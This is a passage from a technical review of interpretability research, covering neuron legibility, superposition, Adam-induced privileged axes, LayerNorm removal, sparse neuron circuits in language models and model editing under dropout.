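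The best evidence that the parts perform meaningful computations comes from recombining them. The researchers fed the output of the addition part into the multiplication part to compute a(a + b), without retraining. They also computed it as a² + ab, using the squaring, multiplication and addition parts. At strengths of 5 and 10, both versions were at least as accurate as the full network. This is a stronger test than a clustering score because the parts had to work in an arrangement they were not trained in.

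### Evidence from larger networks

The largest of these networks is probably Rossigneux and Haroun's image classifier, with about 1.6 million weights in its fully connected layers. Liu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also tried their methods on transformers with only two layers, which learned simple regression or the same five arithmetic tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to fine-tune large language models, but they had not tried this.

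There are obstacles besides size. The experiments with the clearest modules used problems that the researchers had built from separate parts, so they knew what to look for. Shi and colleagues also gave each task its own outputs, so they could measure how much each weight mattered to each task. A language model uses the same outputs for everything it does, and nobody has a complete list of its subtasks. Shi and colleagues leave open whether similar modules would emerge, or could be found, under those conditions.

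## How much do architecture, optimizer and data matter compared with penalties?

Developers choose an architecture, an optimizer and a dataset before they set any penalty, usually for performance alone, but these choices can also affect how legible the network is. The largest reported effect comes from an old image classifier whose deepest neurons became readable when a researcher modernized its architecture. The optimizer and normalization seem to matter less, but researchers understand their effects better because they have changed each one separately.

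### An old image model with newer parts

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was the main test case of early mechanistic interpretability. Researchers found neurons for curves and other simple shapes in its early layers, but almost no neuron in its last layer had a clear meaning. The leading explanation for this lack of clear meaning was superposition.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped with the early work on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, blamed the model's architecture for making it hard to interpret. A new version had ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret and called it the "first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand".

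The result held for versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a large version has neurons for specific kinds. A larger model can still take more work to understand, even if each neuron is clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them.

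Cammarata credits changes that designers introduced after InceptionV1 to help deep layers learn. The residual stream is a likely candidate, since InceptionV1 lacks one, as Longon (2025) notes in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. Without a residual stream, each layer has to pass on everything that later layers need, so its neurons may have to carry old information as well as compute something new. ConvNeXt, a modern image architecture, has residual connections, and Cammarata's team also found its last layer readable. But it differs from InceptionV1 in many other ways, so comparing the whole architectures can't show which change mattered.

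### How Cammarata judged the neurons

Researchers often study a neuron in an image model by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible, but these pictures can be misleading. InceptionV1 learned from many photographs of cats and dogs, so the generated pictures tend to include fur and whiskers even when the neuron would activate without them.

The article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes two changes that Nick Cammarata's team made. They kept the generated pictures close to the activation patterns that real photographs produce, and they looked at what most strongly suppresses each neuron as well as what activates it.

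Using these methods, the team reinterpreted a famous polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes. The neuron also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and round objects suppress it.

The better tools complicate the main comparison, because both the architecture and the tools changed between the original finding of almost no interpretable neurons and the later figure of 99% to 100%. According to 雷峰网, even the original InceptionV1 looks much clearer with the new tools. The tools can't explain the whole improvement, because Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and its deep layers were still messy. To separate the two effects, raters could use the same tools to judge neurons from both architectures, without knowing which network each neuron came from.

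Cammarata presents the work as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed it as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata accepts that the work isn't a full solution and that it's unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Even if every neuron in a network had a clear meaning, a single decision could still depend on hundreds of them at once.

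### Related meanings on one neuron

Many of the neurons that Cammarata considers understandable still respond to several things. Cammarata attributes this to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to more things during training, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An image neuron that first responded to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields as well, and eventually to broccoli.

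If this is right, a neuron's meanings are not arbitrary, because people can trace their history. But a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, and someone who sees only the trained neuron still has to learn that it responds to both rapeseed and broccoli. A stricter test would be whether people can predict the neuron's later meanings from its original one. If they can't, the neuron is about as hard to use as an ordinary polysemantic one.

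Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. Each of the ten neurons had a clear but broader meaning. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated features together.

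This is some of the best evidence against superposition in InceptionV1, but it contradicts the toy models less directly than it may seem to. Merging two of the artificial features in those models offered no useful general category because, unlike curves at different angles, they had nothing in common. A network with 10 neurons in place of 480 may also have stopped distinguishing many things, which would make its neurons clearer by making it less capable.

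Studying single neurons may miss some features even in the early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors missing from the set researchers had found among individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. Cammarata's team disputes the value of such features and found that they responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

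### Why some axes of the residual stream stand out

In theory, a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Features should therefore point in arbitrary directions. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of strength 1 would typically contribute about 1/√1280, or 0.03, to each axis.

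Real models look different. Tim Dettmers found that a few axes in large transformers carry values up to 20 times as large as any other axis does. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, set out to find the cause, using a model with 200 million parameters. They treated the values on all the axes for one token as a sample of numbers and measured its kurtosis:

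kurtosis = average of (value − mean)⁴ / (average of (value − mean)²)²

If features point in random directions, the values should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A few very large values raise the kurtosis sharply. For example, adding a single value of 20 to 999 values from a bell curve with a variance of 1 raises it from 3 to about 83. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation, so the large values did line up with the axes.

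The first suspected cause of the large values was layer normalization, which treats each axis slightly differently, but the values remained with a version that treats all directions alike. The second was rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which suggests that rounding is not the cause.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both performed as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis fell to about 3 in each.

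| Rotation during training | Large values on the stream's axes | Large values on the axes the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes, the same axes |
| The same rotation for every layer | No | Yes |
| A different rotation for each read and write | No | Only slightly |

The large values therefore arise when all the layers compute along the same axes. A model doesn't need these large values to perform well. Elhage and colleagues still suspected that Adam, the optimizer most language models use, causes them, but did not reach a firm conclusion.

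### How Adam picks out axes

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have recently been:

change in weight = −η × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

At the first step, this fraction is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, however small the gradient is. Suppose gradient descent would change two weights by 1 and 0.1. Adam changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees before the step, the two changes become 0.78 and −0.64. Adam turns these into 1 and −1, and rotating back gives a different result:

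| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step in rotated coordinates, after rotating back |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

SGD takes the same step in either set of coordinates, so it has no reason to prefer one. Adam does not.

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so using it to remove Adam's effect from a larger model would require much more training.

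A more practical way is to keep Adam but change its coordinates. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages. This nearly eliminated the large values. Together with the SGD experiment, this result is strong evidence that Adam causes them, although how Adam concentrates activity on particular axes is less clear.

A penalty can shrink an effect that the optimizer produced. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that stronger regularization makes these unusual axes less extreme. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to store at low precision, adds a penalty-like correction for the same purpose. According to that paper, the directions involved carry meaningful information, but their extreme size is mostly a side effect of training.

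### Preferred axes are not necessarily readable axes

An axis with unusually large values is easy to spot, but it may still mix many features. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the axes carry meaning in 12 language models. For each axis of one model, they used some of their 627 sentences to find the most similar axis in another model, then measured the correlation between the two axes on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after rotating the axes at random.

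The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for the rotated ones. The difference is small but reliable, since the original axes did better in all 12 comparisons. They also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant, slightly better than random axes did. But in every model, a rotation chosen to match these properties did much better than the original axes.

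Most of the advantage developed during training. In small Pythia models, the gap between original and rotated axes grew from about 0.003 at the start to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause this growth through the weights that connect MLP neurons to the residual stream. If an axis receives most of its input from a few neurons, it could take on their meanings. They did not test this explanation by changing the optimizer.

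Adam alone therefore does little to make the residual stream easier to interpret. A direct constraint can help much more, as the quotation-mark channel in the weight-sparse models showed.

A transformer works well in many coordinate systems, so a developer could try to choose one that is easy to read. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) successfully trained models with 125 million parameters to use a randomly chosen set of axes in their early and middle layers, without loss of quality. But the training only required activity on different axes to be uncorrelated, which doesn't give each axis a single meaning. If two independent features of equal strength are rotated by 45 degrees, activity on the two axes remains uncorrelated, even though each axis then carries both features.

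Oskin's experiments also show that an architectural change can succeed where a penalty struggles. The aim was to keep the early layers' activity at right angles to the directions that the output layer reads, then move it onto those directions later. When Oskin used only a penalty in the loss, six of eight training runs collapsed, apparently because discarding dimensions was the easiest way to reduce the penalty. With a fixed rotation inserted between the two stages, seven of eight runs succeeded. The samples are small, and only five of nine ordinary runs succeeded, but the difference between the two methods is large.

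In another experiment, Oskin made the intermediate layers easier to read in one sense by training every layer to express its contents in the directions that the output layer uses. Researchers could then translate those contents into likely next words. Performance on the usual tests didn't change, but the effective number of dimensions in the early and middle layers fell from about 25 to 14, so the model may have lost something that those tests don't measure.

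### Taking out layer normalization

Layer normalization makes training more stable. It subtracts the mean from the stream and divides by the standard deviation:

output = scale × (stream − mean) / standard deviation + shift

Layer normalization divides activations by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes the network harder to interpret because the standard deviation depends on the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can add up the contributions of separate parts of the network before the division, but not cleanly after it.

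Suppose one attention head adds 3 in the direction of the right answer and another adds 4 in an unrelated direction at right angles to it. If, for simplicity, we divide by the length of the stream, which is 5, the score for the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. Direct logit attribution, a common method, credits all of this score to the first head and none to the second. But removing the second head reduces the length to 3 and raises the score to 1, so the second head was lowering the score by 0.4 even though it added nothing in the direction of the right answer.

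*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes how to avoid this in GPT-2 small. The procedure gradually removes the normalization layers from the trained model while training it on 500 million more tokens, so that the other weights can adapt. The resulting model's loss was about 0.05 higher, and it scored 0.5 percentage points lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. By the rough conversion from the softmax linear unit experiments, that increase in loss is like losing about a fifth of the model's parameters, though the small drop in accuracy suggests less harm.

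*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the method to larger models, including GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Without normalization, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of each part of the model on the output. In the original models, its error was about 50%.

Removing normalization is sensitive, however, to the training settings and the order of removal. The normalization that feeds attention values always had to be removed one layer at a time, with a gap between layers, while in some runs the other kinds could be removed from all layers at once. The resulting models also differ systematically from the originals, so an explanation of one may not fully apply to the other.

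Removing normalization makes the contributions of a model's parts easier to add up, but it doesn't make neurons monosemantic or circuits small. It should also remove two problems from earlier sections, since the model can no longer offset damage by rescaling the residual stream, and a pruned circuit can no longer amplify a weak signal by discarding the rest of the stream. It is not yet known whether automated searches find better circuits in such models.

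### Can the data explain the difference?

Training data affect how a network represents information. In the earlier examples, rare features led to superposition in toy models, small datasets led to memorization in the grokking experiments, and more training text usually led to larger circuits in weight-sparse transformers. InceptionV1 also has many dog-related neurons because its training set contained so many pictures of dogs.

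If the data decided how hard a network is to interpret, though, networks trained on the same data should be about equally legible. Several controlled comparisons show that they aren't:

| Change, with the training data held fixed | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate in the toy decompression task | Many highly polysemantic neurons gave way to monosemantic ones for 503 of 512 features |
| Adam instead of SGD in a story model | Excess kurtosis rose from about 0 to over 100 |
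| Newer architecture for InceptionV1 | Clear last-layer neurons went from almost none to 99–100%, partly because of better tools |
| Weight-sparse training in story models | Reliably explained weights rose from 1.5% to 9.6% |

The measures are too different to rank these changes by size. The architectural change looks the most impressive, but it was tested the least formally. It has one clear advantage over weight sparsity, because designers adopted the newer architectures for learning better, whereas a weight-sparse model needs far more compute than an equally capable dense one.

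*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a November response to Goodfire's work on language models, makes the strongest claim about data. Despite its title, the essay is mainly about the text that researchers use to test their explanations, not the text that a model learns from. People want interpretability to reveal unexpected behaviour, so an explanation that works only on familiar text has limited value. The essay proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

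The essay suggests testing neurons on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, unusual tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. It reports no experiments, but earlier results support the concern. In the study of single weights, many rules that worked on one sample of text failed on others, more often in dense models. Changing the test text can therefore alter how two training methods compare, as well as their absolute scores.

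The neurons of the retrained InceptionV1 may likewise have clear meanings on photographs like those it was trained on, and much less obvious ones on X-rays or line drawings.

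## Are ordinarily trained language models legible enough already?

Training a model to be legible is useful only to the extent that it makes the model easier to interpret than ordinary training does. A laboratory might accept some of the extra compute that weight-sparse transformers need if ordinary neurons were impossible to interpret. But if most ordinary neurons already have a clear meaning, building better tools to interpret existing models would take much less compute.

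For several years, the evidence suggested that ordinarily trained language models were not legible enough. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Studies from 2026 report much more favourable results, partly because models and tools have changed and partly because researchers now ask different questions about neurons.

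### Evidence that most neurons are readable

In most recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth activation function so that it acts as a gate, and multiplies the two together. The product, which is the neuron's activation, can be strongly positive or negative. The neuron multiplies it by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles" because they can have different meanings.

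In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a mixture-of-experts model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In this model, the chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised loss by only 2.9%.

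They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in words. Another model, given only a description, could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token sample. This is more impressive than the 95% accuracy, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron activates on one passage in a thousand, and the model misjudges 5% of both kinds of passage, it would wrongly flag about 50 passages as activating the neuron for each one it flagged correctly.

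Circuits made of neurons can also be small. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, researchers from Transluce and Stanford University studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Earlier comparisons often used an MLP's output after the layer maps it back to the residual stream, where features have less reason to line up with the axes. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's choice almost perfectly. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

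They then traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The groups make sense, but the researchers picked them by hand and left out more than 90% of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

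### Facts spread over readable neurons

Most older studies judged neurons by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

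In one study, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Their outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different layers to each other.

Facts were spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be legible even though no single neuron stores it, as in the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes.

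### Larger models need more neurons per token

A model can have clear neurons and still use too many of them at once. inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9% in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. As models grew, the share fell in all four families of dense models, but the number rose:

| Dense model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
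|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining a prediction would therefore involve about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

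These counts probably overstate how many neurons a good explanation would need, because the method keeps the strongest activations, and a neuron can be strongly active without affecting the prediction much. The largest OLMo model needs 38% fewer neurons than the largest Granite model, although it is only slightly smaller, so architecture or training may also have a considerable effect on the count.

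### How a router can make neurons look selective

If an expert received only the names of months, a neuron in it that fired on every token would look like a month detector, even though only the router distinguishes months from other tokens.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. The strongest activations of expert neurons fell on unusually few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent to them. The researchers then ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for putting similar items together. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. The researchers haven't repeated the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may be different.

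Sorting tokens among experts still helps someone interpret the model, since an expert's neurons run only on the tokens routed to that expert. But a complete explanation also has to cover the router.

Researchers also disagree about whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than those in dense models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) used classifiers limited to a few neurons at a time and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense MLPs, with a wider gap when routing was sparser. Cammarata's team found the two kinds of model roughly similar. These results could both be right, because Cammarata's team judged what neurons do, while Herbst and colleagues measured how well a few neurons reveal a chosen property.

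### Small groups that do one thing

Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a prediction may depend on how neurons work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly. They ran 10 million prompts through the model, recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, and grouped neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

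They then tested each group on new prompts, using the layers that contain its neurons or a subset of those layers. A group explained a prompt if it passed three tests:

- Removing the group substantially changed the prediction.
- Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changed it, so the layers mattered.
- Keeping only the group in those layers, along with a few neurons that influence many kinds of prompt, largely preserved it.

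One group of six neurons makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but with the group removed it predicts "crucial". Across prompts ending in "an", removing the group changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Keeping these six neurons and four general ones but removing the other 86,006 in the same layers changed it by only 0.08.

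Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect. The researchers call this redundant voting, and it can mislead ablation studies in the same way as the near-copies that dropout encourages. But the amount of redundancy varies. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron destroys the group's effect.

Groups of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. A single group explained the contributions of twelve or more of the model's 32 layers on only 3.3% of prompts. The true figures could be higher, because the method examines only the last token of each prompt and, at each setting, assigns every neuron to at most one group. Still, these groups are far from explaining most of what the model does, even though the work comes from Goodfire, which has made the most optimistic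 claims about single neurons.

Shilov and colleagues speculate that models reserve small groups for common computations that need precise answers, such as grammar and closing brackets. This would fit the toy models, in which only the most important features each get a whole dimension. It would also mean that rare behaviours, which may interest safety researchers most, are the least likely to have a small group of their own.

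### Different meanings of "one job" and "sparse"

The disagreement comes partly from whether researchers judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated inputs but has only one effect on the output. The output is the better guide to what the neuron does, but someone who wants to predict when it fires still has to learn both inputs.

The figures also use different units. Cammarata's 90% refers to poles, so a neuron could have one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative, and both poles would pass. If clean poles were distributed at random, only 81% of neurons would have two. Shone and Dunlap's 1% refers to occasions on which a neuron contributes two concepts at once. It doesn't count neurons that contribute different concepts at different times, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one job.

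Researchers must also choose how much weak activity to include. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Raters might count these as several jobs or a single theme, depending on how strict they are. Some responses that seemed unrelated to the Titanic turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it considered only earlier text. Cammarata therefore treats the 90% as a rough guide. For strong activations in a few smaller samples, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%.

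Tigges and colleagues justify focusing on strong activations by showing that these activations have most of the effect. But a 2.9% rise in loss may not be negligible. Starting from a loss of 2.5, it would be roughly like losing nearly a third of the model's parameters, according to the conversion from the SoLU experiments. Those experiments used very different models, so this is only an indication that the weak activations contain something useful.

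"Sparse" has at least as many meanings:

| What the remaining neurons must preserve | Model | Neurons kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between singular and plural verbs | Llama 3.1 8B | About 200 |
| Six layers' contribution after "an" | Llama 3.1 8B | 6, plus 4 general ones |
| Loss on ordinary text, to within 2.9% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 320 of 4,096 expert neurons per layer |
| Loss on ordinary text, to within 2.9% | Gemma 3 27B | 286,000 per token |

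The verb circuit needs so few neurons because it has to preserve only one distinction, while the researchers hold everything else at its average. Preserving predictions on ordinary text requires neurons for grammar, topic, style and everything else that affects the next word.

The count of 320 expert neurons also excludes a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included it, the fraction of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking the shared and chosen experts' neurons together reduced that fraction to 12% at the same loss.

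### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

If most neurons have a single function, superposition may occur mainly elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical transformers use something like superposition to compress the residual stream but not the neurons. The claim concerns networks at or near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

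Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. For example, if 100 active features each overlap by 0.05 with the direction that a neuron reads, and the signs are random, their combined error is typically 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. That is half the strength of a feature with strength 1.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. It has to carry information between all the layers, whereas each MLP has its own, wider row of neurons.
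- A network could correct the errors, but this would probably take more resources than it saved.
- When Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model's weights into pieces, they found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons.

The fourth reason is the most direct evidence, but it isn't conclusive. When there are fewer pieces than neurons, each piece could have its own neuron, but it doesn't follow that each one does. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and the dense layer's neurons were heavily mixed, which is evidence on the other side.

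Even if Linsefors is right, superposition in the stream makes the connections between neurons hard to read. We can calculate how strongly one neuron directly affects another by taking the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input weights. When more neurons share the stream than it has dimensions, some of these connections exist only because the neurons' directions happen to overlap.

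Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, reports accidental connections of this kind in a one-layer model. The researchers trained a transcoder, which imitates an MLP using features that are rarely active, to get clearer units than neurons. They calculated every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model normally outweigh its effect, so it does little harm, but a person reading the connections would find it first.

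Clear features were not enough to make even this tiny model easy to read. Writing out every connection turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Removing the least effective 85% raised loss by only 0.1, but that still left about 50 million, or 17 times the original number of parameters. Helpful and harmful connections also occurred at every strength, so keeping only the strongest would not separate them.

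An output vector's meaning may also depend on the strength at which it is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A direction therefore need not have one fixed meaning, so researchers should test a neuron's effect at the strengths that actually occur. Hewitt optimized the vector to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary neurons do.

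### What a regularizer would still have to improve

Ordinary neurons are already legible enough for some uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training any new tool. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Laboratories don't need to train their models differently for these uses.

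If the audits are right, a regularizer that gives each neuron one meaning can also add little, since the share can rise only from about 90% to 100%. But the 90% is a preliminary estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a labelling study. The remainder could also matter. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If its neurons were as clean as those in Qwen3-32B, between 53,000 and 106,000 poles would still be unexplained. That may be acceptable for finding the cause of a known behaviour, but it is too many to rule out unknown behaviours.

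The number of neurons behind each prediction could be reduced further. Ordinary models need more neurons per token as they grow, but when Cetin and colleagues trained models with an L1 penalty, which they used for speed, the larger models had fewer active neurons in each MLP. The models trained with the penalty were fairly small, though, and their neurons still need to be tested for legibility.

A regularizer could also make the connections between neurons clearer. Weight sparsity does this most directly, but neuron audits can't reveal the benefit because they examine neurons one at a time.

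Redundancy may be harder to reduce, since neither dropout nor weight decay discourages spare copies. Penalties with an exponent below 1 discourage them in theory, but the supporting results come from much smaller networks than the language models in these audits.

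## Does training for localization make models easier to edit?

Developers sometimes want to change one thing in a finished model, such as updating an outdated fact or removing dangerous knowledge of virology. If the model stored that thing in one known place, they could change it there and leave everything else alone. This would help more with removing knowledge than with updating it, because a new answer only has to override the old one, wherever it is stored, while permanent removal has to reach every copy.

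### How editing works and how researchers score it

Suppose researchers want a model to complete "Paris is located in" with "Italy". They often insert falsehoods like this because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. A good edit should still work when someone rewords the prompt, and it shouldn't move Marseille to Italy as well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score these three properties separately, with 1 as the best result. Their basic formula is:

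rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures side effects on similar subjects. It is 1 if the probability of the inserted answer stays the same and 0 if it changes as much as it possibly could. With invented probabilities, an edit might score as follows:

| Score | Prompt | Probability of "Italy" before | After | Result |
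|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | Paris is located in | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | Paris is situated in | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Neighbourhood | Marseille is located in | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

This edit looks excellent on the first test alone, but it has partly failed on the other two.

MEND is a gradient-based editing method. Ordinary fine-tuning would compute how each weight should change to make the new answer more likely, then change the weights accordingly, often with side effects. MEND first passes the proposed change through a small second network, the editor. The editor initially leaves the change as it is, then learns to adjust it by minimizing:

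editor loss = c × (−log probability of the new answer) + change in predictions about unrelated facts

ReFT is a representation-based method. It leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, h, while the model runs:

new activations = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here R picks out a few directions, Rh gives the current values along them, and Wh + b gives the learned values that replace them. The part of h at right angles to those directions stays the same.

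### Dropout and editing

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* used both methods to test whether dropout makes facts harder to edit. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained BERT-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text, with no dropout or with a dropout rate of 0.1. They also trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with no dropout or with a rate of 0.3. These models saw their training text only once, so they had little chance to overfit, the problem dropout is meant to prevent.

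The models trained without dropout performed better on every measure:

- Both kinds of model predicted unseen text better.
- The Pythia models more often preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs covering 67 grammatical phenomena.
- After fine-tuning, BERT answered questions about a passage better and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than not using it at all. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Developers had already been lowering the rate, from 0.5 in the original work on dropout to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, and LLaMA's developers reported none.

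The editing tests covered only BERT. The researchers shuffled the answers within each type of fact, so that one person's birthplace might go to another, and trained MEND to insert the new pairings. They tested the edits on phrasings that MEND hadn't seen. After enough pretraining, edits succeeded slightly more often in the model without dropout. The difference was statistically reliable across five runs, but it was at most about half a percentage point, since all of the success rates were between roughly 99.2% and 99.7%. With ReFT, about 92% to 94% of edits succeeded, and the models with and without dropout didn't differ significantly.

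Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of each fact, some of which an edit might miss. This fits the theory of dropout, but they didn't count copies or check whether the failed edits had missed any. The model without dropout was also better at its training task, so a simpler explanation may be that better models are easier to edit. Comparing models at equal loss would help separate the two explanations.

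The test was also easy enough that nearly every edit succeeded, so even a large difference in how the models store facts may have barely affected the score. The study doesn't report side effects separately, so one model's edits could have disturbed more unrelated facts without the results showing it.

### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

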